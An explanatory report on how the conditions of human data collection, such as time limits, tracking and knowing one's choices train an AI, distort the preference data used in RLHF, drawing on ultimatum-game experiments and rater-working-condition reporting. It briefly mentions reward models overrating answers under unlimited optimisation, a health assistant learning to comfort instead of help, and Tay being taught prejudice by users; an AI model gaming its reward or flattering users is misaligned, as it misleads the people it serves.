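# How the conditions under which human data is collected distort the values AI systems learn

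## How human judgments become training data, and what counts as distortion

Developers train many AI systems partly on human judgments. People write sample answers for a chatbot to copy, pick the better of two replies, score a text for harmfulness, or drive a car while a computer records the steering. This data contains standards that are hard to write down as rules, such as what makes an answer helpful or a lane change considerate. Training on it assumes that how people behave while producing the data represents what they want.

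People often produce this data in unusual circumstances. A paid worker may judge items alone for hours, under time limits, with software that logs their pace and a screen that offers only a few buttons. The *collection conditions* of the data are the setting, the observers, the time limits, the pay, the instructions and the interface. If people judge differently under those conditions than they would elsewhere, a system that learns from the data learns the difference too.

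Little of the evidence on this comes from AI training. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied for decades how the setting in which people are asked a question affects their answers, and much of what anyone can say about training data relies on their work.

### From a judgment to a trained system

A *demonstration* is a recorded example of a person doing a task. The simplest way to use one is imitation, in which the developer adjusts the system until it gives high probability to what the person wrote or did. In inverse reinforcement learning, which is less direct, the developer searches for a goal that would explain the person's behavior and then has the system pursue that goal.

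*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three limits of imitation. Good sample answers are expensive to write, a fixed set of them does not keep up when people's wishes change, and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy. Most people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, so developers also collect *comparisons*, in which a *rater* sees two outputs for the same request and chooses one.

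Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a current source is worth checking. The person preferred the second reply, which was correct but also longer and more careful in tone. The label does not record which of these qualities made the person prefer it.

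The standard way of using comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions, largely by imitation. Second, the developer trains a separate model, the *reward model*, on the comparisons. It takes a request and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably prefer. Third, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model toward higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point, because training it toward higher scores without limit tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Raters take no part in this last step, since the reward model supplies as many scores as the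 training needs.

A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the raters' choices to the reward model's numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the rewards gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −1 gives 27%. Training works backward from the recorded choices to the rewards that make those choices as probable as possible. If raters chose A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Only gaps can be learned this way, as Liu and colleagues point out, because adding ten to every reward leaves every probability the same.

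The recorded label contains less information than the rater's judgment. Lambert notes that some early language-model projects asked raters to mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, then reduced the response to a win or loss. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so a rater who finds the two answers equally good still has to pick one.

### When the reward depends on the rater's state

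In the Bradley–Terry formula the reward belongs to the answer. It has no term for the person judging or for the kind of day that person is having. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, add one. They let the reward depend on the rater's state s, meaning the person's mood, attention and self-control at that moment:

P(A preferred to B, in state s) = σ(r(A|s) − r(B|s))

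A dataset mixes labels from raters in many states, so the reward model learns from the average of σ(r(A|s) − r(B|s)) over those states. The paper applies this to the hypothesis that strained raters judge differently, for which it offers an audit plan but no measurements of actual RLHF raters. The same algebra applies to the effects of a time limit, an observer or a badly laid-out screen.

In an invented example, A is a short answer and B is a thorough one. In ordinary life, a group of people is indifferent between them, so the gap is 0 and they choose each half the time. During data collection, the same people work under time pressure, which makes short answers more attractive. The gap rises to 1, and they choose A in 73% of comparisons.

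If every label comes from the clocked sessions, the reward model learns a gap of 1, the same gap it would learn from people who really do like short answers. If half the labels come from the clocked sessions and half from ordinary life, A wins (50 + 73.1)/2, or about 61.6%, of the comparisons. The gap that reproduces 61.6% is ln(0.616/0.384), or about 0.47, which matches neither the rater's gap of 1 when hurried nor the same person's gap of 0 at home.

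More labels do not help. With 50 labels, a 95% confidence interval around 61.6% runs from about 48% to 75%, so the developer could not rule out indifference (50%). With 5,000, the interval shrinks to roughly 60% to 63%, and the developer would rule out 50% with great confidence, even though 50% is the right answer if ordinary life is the standard.

*Random error* mostly averages out. Suppose the raters' states add a point of reward to the short answer on half the occasions and subtract one on the other half. A then wins 73.1% of the time in one state and 26.9% in the other, which averages to 50%, and more labels bring the estimate closer to that average. Random swings do make strong preferences look weaker than they are. Where people prefer A by a gap of 2, swings of one point either way leave a learned gap of about 1.67, because σ flattens out near 100%, though A still beats B. A *shared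 bias*, a shift in the same direction across many raters, does not average out.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also work through an example with smaller numbers, again illustrative. If a fifth of the labels come from raters in a shifted state, and the shift raises A's chances by 15 points, the recorded share moves from 50% to 53%, a gap of about 0.12. That gap is tiny for a single pair of answers, but if the same tilt recurs across thousands of similar requests, the final training step can enlarge it. At the ideal end point of that step, an extra gap of Δr multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.

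With a penalty of 0.1 (also an invented figure), the gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and the gap of 0.47 from the clocked example multiplies them by about 110. With the larger gap, a language model that began by giving short and thorough answers equally often would end up choosing the short one more than 99% of the time, for people who do not care which they get. A weak bias in the labels can therefore become a strong bias in the model, although actual training may not reach the ideal end point, and nobody has measured how far a shift of this kind grows in a real system.

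The usual quality checks are a poor defense against these distortions. Many projects look for raters who disagree with their colleagues, but raters under the same time pressure will tend to agree with one another. Shared conditions can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, which is a guess because no one has published the correlation among RLHF raters. By a standard formula from survey statistics, their judgments carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the average, but a developer who treats the raters as independent will calculate a margin of error that is much too small.

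Developers also can't easily tell afterward which labels were distorted. Datasets that outsiders can analyze typically include the request, the two answers and the rater's choice, often with a time stamp and sometimes with a code for the rater. They seldom record how long the rater had been working or what the rater had just read.

### The right people, under the right conditions

Much of the research on bias in human labels concerns *who* does the labeling. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review some of it, including a finding that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Distortion by collection conditions is a separate problem that concerns whether the people chosen could answer according to their own judgment.

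An unrepresentative sample and distorting collection conditions are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of a country and still get distorted answers from everyone in it by putting them all under the same time pressure. Another could question a dozen friends over a long dinner and get sincere answers from people who don't represent the population. Better sampling would solve the second developer's problem but not the first's.

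A large literature also covers how to combine the answers of people who disagree. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this work skips a step, and that researchers should first ask whether the answers are preferences at all, since some come from people who hold no opinion on the matter.

Raters may not be "answering as themselves", because they are given long instructions, full of priorities and corner cases, that the buyers and vendors of preference data have agreed on. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters follow those instructions or their own values. A company that wants its rules applied does not want raters to substitute their own preferences. Conditions still matter in that case, because a hurried rater may apply a rule less carefully than a rested one. But they then distort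 how the rule is applied, and the values at stake are those of the people who wrote it.

### Distorted compared with what?

To call data distorted is to compare it with a *baseline*. In the clocked example, ordinary life was assumed to be the baseline, but there are at least two other candidates.

Everyday behavior is the most obvious baseline for judging distortion, and answers can be checked against it. Ghafouri and colleagues' criteria for a genuine preference include whether an answer predicts what the person actually chooses, along with whether it stays stable over time, holds up when the question is reworded, and fits sensibly with the person's related attitudes. But people regret a good deal of their everyday behavior, and many rating tasks have no counterpart in it. Hardly anyone, for example, regularly compares two chatbot replies to a stranger's question about a dangerous chemical.

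Someone who distrusts habit may prefer the judgment a person would reach after reflection, with time and information. By that standard, the spontaneous reaction is itself the distortion. Ghafouri and colleagues worry, for example, that a health assistant trained on ratings could learn to say what comforts patients in the moment instead of what helps them over time. But nobody can observe where reflection would end. Somebody has to decide how much time is enough and which facts to supply, and those decisions are also collection conditions.

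A developer releasing a product has reason to care instead about how people judge in the situation where they will use the system. Lambert raises another open question here, which is whether preferences collected in a professional setting carry over to eventual users. By this standard, hurry is not automatically a fault. If drivers will consult an assistant while they wait at a red light, a rater with ten seconds may be a better guide than one with ten minutes. The standard works well for a narrow product but is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which people use in many situations. The answer that suits a student at a desk may not suit the same student panicking the night before an exam.

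So the same label can count as accurate by one baseline and distorted by another, and the difference is substantive. One argument from psychology is that no way of asking is free of conditions that shape the answer. On this view, people form many of their preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than consulting a complete ranking already in their heads. Psychologists call these *constructed preferences*. Ghafouri and colleagues summarize one account of political opinions in which a person holds considerations both for and against a position and draws on whichever are prominent when asked. If others are prominent the next time, the person can give a different answer without having lied or changed their mind. They also cite the well-known result that people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality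 rate".

The classic demonstration is *preference reversal*, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971. They used pairs of gambles in which one offered a high chance of a modest win and the other a low chance of a large one. An illustrative pair is a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, which are worth the same on average. When people chose between the two gambles, many took the likely win. When the same people named the price at which they would sell each gamble, many put the higher price on the long shot. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while choosing gives more weight to the odds. Both answers are sincere, but which gamble ranks higher depends on the method of asking, or *elicitation*, and neither method is obviously the neutral one.

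These experiments used bets, and the results may not carry over to chatbot answers, but the parallel is close enough to be a concern. Some developers collect comparisons directly, while others collect scores for single answers and then pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. If reversals also occur with chatbot answers, the second method could record a different winner from the one the same rater would have picked when shown both answers.

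Ghafouri and colleagues still distinguish distortion from real preference. If a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts, they accept this as a real but weak preference and think training on it is defensible. They object to variation that depends on the wording or the order of presentation, which a model should not learn. They also grant that many RLHF tasks involve plain differences in quality, where stable preferences probably exist. For example, the reply that named Jacob Zuma would lose in almost any interface. The problem lies mainly in judgments of harm, appropriateness, political neutrality and the like.

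The argument does rule out a reward r(A) that doesn't depend on s. One can then define distortion as the average share of choices for A under the collection conditions minus the average share under the baseline conditions. In the half-and-half version of the clocked example, that is 61.6 minus 50, or 11.6 percentage points. Anyone who alleges distortion needs to explain where the baseline share comes from. An experiment that compares two artificial settings can show that conditions change the answers, but not which setting is closer to any of the three baselines.

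Repeating a question can fail to reveal distortion, because a rater who always works under the same time limit can give the same answer every week, and to every rewording, and still answer differently than they would at home.

### How much human feedback still matters

Developers still rely on human judgments, but by 2026 a good part of training proceeds without them. When a program can check the result, as with a math problem or a piece of code, the check can supply the reward. For other tasks, AI judges now do much of the comparing. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle. More recently, developers have given an AI judge a list of criteria for each request and rewarded the answers that satisfy them.

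Much of the change is due to price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Models have largely replaced people in writing sample answers. Lambert finds the picture more mixed for preferences, because academic studies report that AI comparisons work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

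The companies' documents confirm the mixture but don't give proportions. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes training that aims at the values in a written constitution and draws on synthetic data from other models. The company also engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A July summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. As Lambert says, the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

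Ghafouri and colleagues argue that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, where judgments are also most value-laden and hardest to check by machine. They take seriously the possibility that the effects of time pressure and interface design on raters will matter less each year. AI judges are getting better and cheaper while human labor costs about what it always did, and a growing share of training can be checked automatically. But AI judges, they add, rest on the same assumption as everything else in the field, that a human rating measures something stable. Developers train and test these judges with the help of human ratings, so a bias in the ratings can carry over to the judges. The paper does not measure how much of it does.

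Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", meaning messy to collect but reliable after enough filtering, while AI preference data is consistent from label to label but prone to systematic errors. If that is right, developers have more reason to worry about AI judges than about human raters. But the rule is a practitioner's impression, and in the same book Lambert warns that human comparisons contain biases that easily pass into the finished model, such as a preference for flattery and long answers. Lambert also asks, but does not answer, how hours of repetitive labeling change what a person prefers. Filtering would not settle that question, because it removes raters who differ from the rest and would miss a bias they all share.

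## People who are told that their choices will train an AI

Paid raters know that a machine will learn from their choices, which people making ordinary choices usually don't think about. If that knowledge alone changes what raters choose, nearly all the data that developers collect on purpose shares a bias. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have tested this idea in bargaining experiments since 2023. Their participants played for small sums of money and never compared chatbot answers, so this is evidence from psychology. But some believed that they were producing training data, which brings the experiments closer to AI training than most research on how settings affect answers.

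### A bargaining game with a reminder on the screen

The experiments use the ultimatum game, which economists introduced in 1982. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, both receive nothing. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and takes $8 away from the proposer. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

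Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, analyzed the choices of 213 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI as the proposer and 12 with another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

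Researchers randomly assigned 110 people to a training group and 103 to a control group. The training group was told that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, they also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group was told nothing about training and saw no webcam. Neither group had a time limit.

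The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did (t = 2.62, p = 0.01), but the groups did not differ significantly on fair offers (t = −0.55, p = 0.58). The difference between the groups depended significantly on whether the offer was fair (F = 8.97, p = 0.003). A second analysis, which used the exact dollar amounts, gave mostly similar results. In the training group, acceptance rose more steeply with each extra dollar offered (β = 0.17, p = 0.0018), although the overall difference between the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.064).

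These statistics show that the change is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't directly show how large it was. The t value and group sizes imply a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest. If rejection rates followed a bell curve in both groups, a random member of the training group would reject more unfair offers than a random member of the control group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

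Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no detectable difference. Most earlier studies had found that people tolerate more unfairness from machines. Treiman and colleagues suggest that an anonymous outline of a head on a screen may provoke less anger than an actual person across the table.

### An AI that only other people would meet

Self-interest could easily explain the first result. The training group expected to face the AI later, when their bonus would rise from 5% to 15% of their winnings. An AI that had learned that low offers fail would presumably offer them more. Kool told TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, that this was "not super surprising", since many studies show people accepting small costs now for a benefit later.

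The second experiment in the 2023 paper therefore added a third group, whose members were told that their responses would train an AI that other participants would encounter but they never would. The three groups had 335 people in total. The table shows the difference between each training group and its control group in both experiments, with a rough conversion into standard deviations (SD).

| Training group | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
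|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, would meet the AI | fewer accepted: t = 2.62, p = 0.01, about 0.36 SD | no difference: t = −0.55, p = 0.58 |
| Experiment 2, would meet the AI | fewer accepted: t = 4.67, p < 0.001, about 0.62 SD | fewer accepted: t = 3.55, p < 0.001, about 0.47 SD |
| Experiment 2, only others would meet it | fewer accepted: t = 4.99, p < 0.001, about 0.69 SD | fewer accepted: t = 2.08, p = 0.04, about 0.29 SD |

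People who trained the AI for strangers rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves (p = 0.69). So expecting to meet the AI later had no detectable additional effect.

The second experiment didn't fully reproduce the first. Both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, mainly because they accepted $4 less often. In the first experiment, both groups had accepted $4 equally often. Proposers in this game offer around 40% on average, so $4 is a fairly ordinary offer.

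This could strongly affect a system that learned from the data. Suppose an AI proposer learns how often people accept each offer and makes the one that earns it the most on average. In an invented example, ordinary responders accept $3 in 65% of cases, $4 in 90% and $5 in 98%. The AI keeps $7, $6 or $5 when they accept, so these offers earn it an average of $4.55, $5.40 and $4.90, and it offers $4. Now suppose that responders who know they are training the AI accept $3 only half the time but accept $4 as often as before. The AI still offers $4, so the distortion in its data doesn't change its behavior. But if acceptance of $4 also drops, to 80%, that offer earns only $4.80, and the AI switches to $5, an even split. The 2023 paper reports how people behaved but not how an AI trained on their choices behaved, so it doesn't show which of these cases is realistic.

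### The webcam, and the return session

The picture of a webcam is a weakness of the first design because it could have made people feel watched, and people often behave better when they are. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) addressed this and other objections in five experiments, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences as *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people who believed they were training an AI shifted toward demanding fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

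In one experiment, described in GovTech's 2024 newspaper report *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the researchers took the webcam off the training group's screen. People still gave up money by refusing unfair offers, so the camera itself is unlikely to be the cause. They may still have felt they had an audience, since they knew an AI would learn from their choices. But the control group knew that researchers were recording their answers too, so simply being part of a study can't account for the difference.

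Participants might also have been motivated by reciprocity, training a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers were doing the same for them. TRIADS describes a variation in which the researchers said that nobody in the study would meet the AI after its training. The results were "remarkably similar", which is hard to explain by reciprocity because participants could not expect to face a fair AI in return.

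In the 2024 paper, participants returned two or three days after a first session of about five minutes. The researchers told them explicitly that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had been in the training group kept rejecting unfair offers as they had before. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new way of playing had become a habit.

Five minutes is not long to form a habit, and the result has other possible explanations. Someone who refused $2 on Monday may refuse it on Wednesday to be consistent, or because they remember the game as one in which you refuse $2. Or the first session may have changed what they consider fair. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught*, an ultimatum game study with no AI training, measured people's responses to unfair offers before and after they learned someone else's preferences, and concluded that a dislike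 of unequal splits can be learned. Perhaps people can also learn a fairness standard from their own recent choices. A habit would probably fade after the person had played the ordinary game for a while, whereas a changed standard might also appear in other games. A return session with the same game can't distinguish the two.

Whichever explanation is right, the persistence makes distortion harder to measure. A developer could check for distortion by having the same raters make some choices that will be used for training and some that won't, then comparing the two sets. If the raters' behavior from training carries over to the unused choices, the comparison will understate the distortion. It is safer to compare the raters with people who have never done the training task, as Treiman and colleagues did with their control groups, but a company with a stable pool of experienced raters can't do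 this with the raters it has.

### An AI that learns to accept or refuse

In the experiments so far, the AI was learning to make offers, so rejecting a bad offer was principled and, for anyone who would meet the AI later, possibly also profitable. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated the two by reversing the AI's role. In three experiments, some participants were told they would be training an AI to respond to offers. In a follow-up session, they or other participants would make offers to it.

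With this design, a person who accepts an unfair offer can gain both now and in the next session. Suppose someone accepts $2 out of $10 and the AI learns to do the same. The person has $2 now, and in the next session can offer the AI $2 and keep $8. If the person refuses, they get nothing now and may later face an AI that rejects anything below $4 or $5. A player who wanted the most money would therefore accept every offer, which would train the AI to accept low ones.

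Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. This counts against the idea that people were working out how to earn more from the AI later, which had seemed a natural explanation of the first experiment. Treiman and colleagues infer that people training an AI rely more on intuition (a quick response driven by social norms) than on deliberation (reasoning aimed at personal gain).

The experiments support the part about personal gain better than the part about speed. A person who thinks hard may still decide, for unselfish reasons, that a machine ought to refuse a bad deal, and would then make the same rejections as someone acting on momentary irritation. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what participants were thinking, or testing whether they still reject bad deals when they have to wait and give reasons.

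Participants in the 2024 experiments were not asked about their strategies, according to WashU, and Kool thought the setting might simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," Kool said. In that case, participants were not trying to teach the AI anything. Mentioning AI training might just make people think more about fairness, as mentioning many other things might.

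### Did people misreport their values?

In the experiments, people chose differently when they thought a machine would learn from them. This difference can be interpreted in more than one way, but the training groups did not lie. They gave up real money, if only a little, when they rejected offers, and rejecting an offer is as sincere a choice as accepting one.

In the GovTech report, Treiman gives the example of people who know that their driving will train a self-driving car. They might drive more carefully than usual and so teach the car to drive perfectly. But people in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, and a car that stops at every one could be more dangerous there, presumably because the driver behind doesn't expect it to stop. "AI might need to learn to run yellows," Treiman said, if that is what people tend to do.

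The recordings in this example could be used to predict what other drivers will do or to decide what the car itself should do. The careful recordings are wrong for prediction, because they would lead the car to expect everyone else to brake. They may be better for deciding how the car should drive. Many people who run yellow lights would not want a fleet of cars to copy them, and it isn't dishonest to drive well when you know that thousands of cars will drive as you do. But a driver who stops at every yellow on an empty road has not considered the pickup truck that could be behind them in real traffic, so even a sincere demonstration of how cars ought to behave can be a bad guide there.

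The same holds for the ultimatum game. The control group provides better data for an AI meant to forecast which offers people will accept in an ordinary negotiation. The training group might provide better data on how people think an AI should treat them, but only if its members were expressing a view about AI. If the standard is what people want on reflection, the answer depends on why the training group chose as it did, which is unsettled. Its choices would be closer to that standard if they came from a considered judgment about how machines should behave, and further from it if they came from momentary irritation at the words "train AI".

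Some evidence suggests that people hold machines to different standards. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how socially appropriate each possible move was in the ultimatum game and in the simpler dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. They applied different norms to a person's decisions than to a language model's. That makes it plausible that the people in Treiman's experiments were teaching the AI the behavior they expected of AI. But rating a move costs the rater no money, and the study did not ask anyone to train a system. A direct test would ask the same participants how they want an AI to play, then check whether their answers predict how much their choices shift when they are training one.

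The participants also didn't know how the AI would learn. The 2023 paper points out that it could have been learning to make fair offers, to maximize its own earnings or even to minimize theirs, and that the result depends on what people assumed. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt if they know how the AI learns, perhaps by punishing low offers more severely if they hear that it is trying to maximize its own earnings. If so, even a brief or vague explanation of how the system will learn could change what raters choose.

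### One trainer among many

Treiman's participants had good reason to think that their choices would count. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had already studied what happens when people know whom their training data will affect, and their results were less encouraging about human generosity. Participants played 30 rounds of the dictator game, each time choosing between two ways to divide points worth real money. A machine-learning algorithm then used those choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and carried out its prediction. The algorithm's decision was part of the experiment and determined what people earned, whereas the 2023 paper on the ultimatum game studies does not report how the AI later behaved.

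When dictators learned that their choices would also train the algorithm for a future pair of players, they did not become more generous. They gave more only when their own payoff was linked to that of the future pair and there was a 50% chance that the dictator's and the receiver's later payoffs would be swapped, so they might get the share that the algorithm gave the receiver.

This may be consistent with the finding that people will give up money to train a fair AI for strangers, because the studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who didn't. The economists varied who else would be affected, but all of their dictators knew that they were training an algorithm, including those in the baseline group. Knowing about the training may change behavior, with additional beneficiaries then making little difference. In the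 ultimatum game studies, people also behaved alike whether they were training the AI for themselves or for others.

A companion experiment by the same economists is more relevant to commercial AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022), dictators supplied an algorithm's training data alone, with one other person, or as one of 100 people. Those who shared the role, whether with one person or with 99, chose more selfishly than those who trained the algorithm alone. Sole trainers behaved much the same whether the algorithm would later affect them or only other people. Klockmann and colleagues therefore attribute the selfishness to a weaker feeling of responsibility rather than to the smaller effect of each choice on the dictator's own later earnings.

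A large language model usually has a great many raters. If the result carries over, raters on a commercial project may feel much less that they are teaching a machine how to behave than players who are told on screen in every round that their offer will train an AI. The shift toward fairness could then be smaller than in Treiman's experiments, and raters might even shift the other way.

People also have to notice that they are training an AI if this is to affect their choices. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) asked some ultimatum game players whether they agreed to let their choices train an AI, and offered them information on how it would use the data. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, short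 and detailed notices led to similar reading times and similar changes in behavior.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that a notice about AI training changes the data only when people engage with it. But reading it was voluntary, so those who did may already have been more concerned about fairness or AI. The earlier experiments, which randomly assigned people to the training group, are better evidence that the information itself changes behavior. The consent study also implies that a dataset from a product with a privacy notice probably combines choices from a few people who have the AI in mind with choices from many who have forgotten about it, and a record of who clicked "agree" would not separate the two groups.

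### Small stakes, one game, and Tay

Participants in these experiments had little money at stake. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers drew one of the 24 rounds at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so refusing a $3 offer cost 15 cents at most. If each amount came up equally often, a person who refused every unfair offer gave up about five cents on average over the session. The university's statement that fairness might cost people "a few bucks" doesn't fit that payment rule. Earlier research shows that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have outweighed the wish for a fair AI.

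The small stakes seriously limit any claim about how much people will sacrifice for fairness, but they matter less for training data. Raters normally lose no money by saying which chatbot answer they prefer, so in that respect a game for pennies resembles rating work more closely than a game for a week's wages would. The online sample also matters less for training data. People who do short paid tasks on Prolific don't represent the public, but they are probably not so different from many of the people who label data.

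The reliance on one game is harder to excuse. The ultimatum game has an obvious fair answer, an even split, so anyone who wants to set the AI a good example knows what to do. In most rating tasks, a good example is much less obvious, so people who try to set one may disagree about what to do, and their ratings may partly cancel out. The same three researchers ran follow-ups in 2025 and 2026 that changed the AI's role and the consent procedure but kept the game.

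Some evidence suggests that this tendency extends beyond bargaining. Treiman got the idea from recommended videos, and told the newspaper about deliberately swiping past some so that the algorithm would show fewer like them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this sort of behavior in an online lab experiment and found that users change their behavior to influence later recommendations. A person may avoid clicking on a video they would like to watch because they don't want more like it. The click data then understates how much they wanted to watch that video, although it may be quite accurate about what they want the system to recommend next.

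People who know that a machine is learning from them do not always teach it to be fair. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users set out to make it racist, sexist and antisemitic, and succeeded so quickly that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The episode can't show how common such behavior is, because the users chose themselves, there was no control group, and nobody measured how they wrote when they weren't training a chatbot. But like the training groups in the ultimatum game, these users knew they were training an AI, and they used that knowledge to teach it prejudice instead of fairness. A developer who expected all trainers to exaggerate their fairness, and adjusted the data to compensate, would have made a system like Tay worse.

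## Raters who are timed, recorded and scored at work

Commercial raters, unlike the people who taught Tay prejudice, are paid and have their work checked. They usually work for a contractor that sets the pace, records activity and scores the results against written guidelines. Most public knowledge of the job comes from reporters, unions, campaigners and the raters themselves. Research on how such conditions affect people comes mostly from laboratories and ordinary workplaces, and very little of it checks whether these conditions change which answer a rater prefers.

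### Ten minutes per task

The best-documented raters are those who work on Google's models, many of them through GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by Hitachi. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, joined GlobalLogic as a "writing analyst" in spring 2024. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025) reports that she rated text and short films made by Gemini and flagged violent and sexual material, which the job description had not mentioned. She had dozens of tasks a day and about ten minutes for each. She told the newspaper that the pressure caused anxiety and panic attacks, and that her employer offered no mental-health support.

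Other raters in the same investigation described guidelines that changed rapidly. One, quoted by Futurism, had no idea how the work "was being used or to what end". The players in the ultimatum game experiments, by contrast, had a constant reminder of how their responses would be used.

Tight deadlines are common elsewhere too. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Many of these workers see an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those who do said it was often too short for accurate work. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. People with grievances are more likely to answer a union's survey, so these percentages may overstate how common the problems are.

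A short deadline limits what a rater can check. Google's guidelines for its chatbot, then called Bard, told some raters to grade answers using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and told them they did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check". Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* describes a training example in which contractors judged Bard's dosage advice for Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. A rater who can't verify the dose can still pick the answer that sounds more like a doctor's, and the recorded label doesn't show whether the rater checked the dose or went by how the answer sounded.

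The median worker in the union survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. GlobalLogic paid its first "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour, then hired others through third-party contractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reproduces an AFP story reporting that almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic in September 2025, after several had complained about pay. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025) quotes Google's response that the raters work for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, not for Alphabet.

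Raters paid by the task, or paid only while tasks are available, have a reason to work fast whether or not they are timed. They may also have mixed feelings about doing the work well. In the union survey, 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* reports the same belief among freelancers in Britain, the United States and Australia. Nobody has tested whether raters who believe this give different ratings from those who think they are improving a product.

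### What the software records

The most detailed allegations of tracking are against Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI. More than 900,000 freelancers use it to write prompts and rank answers for customers including Meta, OpenAI and Google. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints with European regulators, which it announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

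The GDPR complaints against Scale AI describe up to 19 trackers that follow people while they work, including by recording their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Workers also have to send identity documents and a video of their face to a verification company. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, describes advertising pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, which have nothing to do with supervision.

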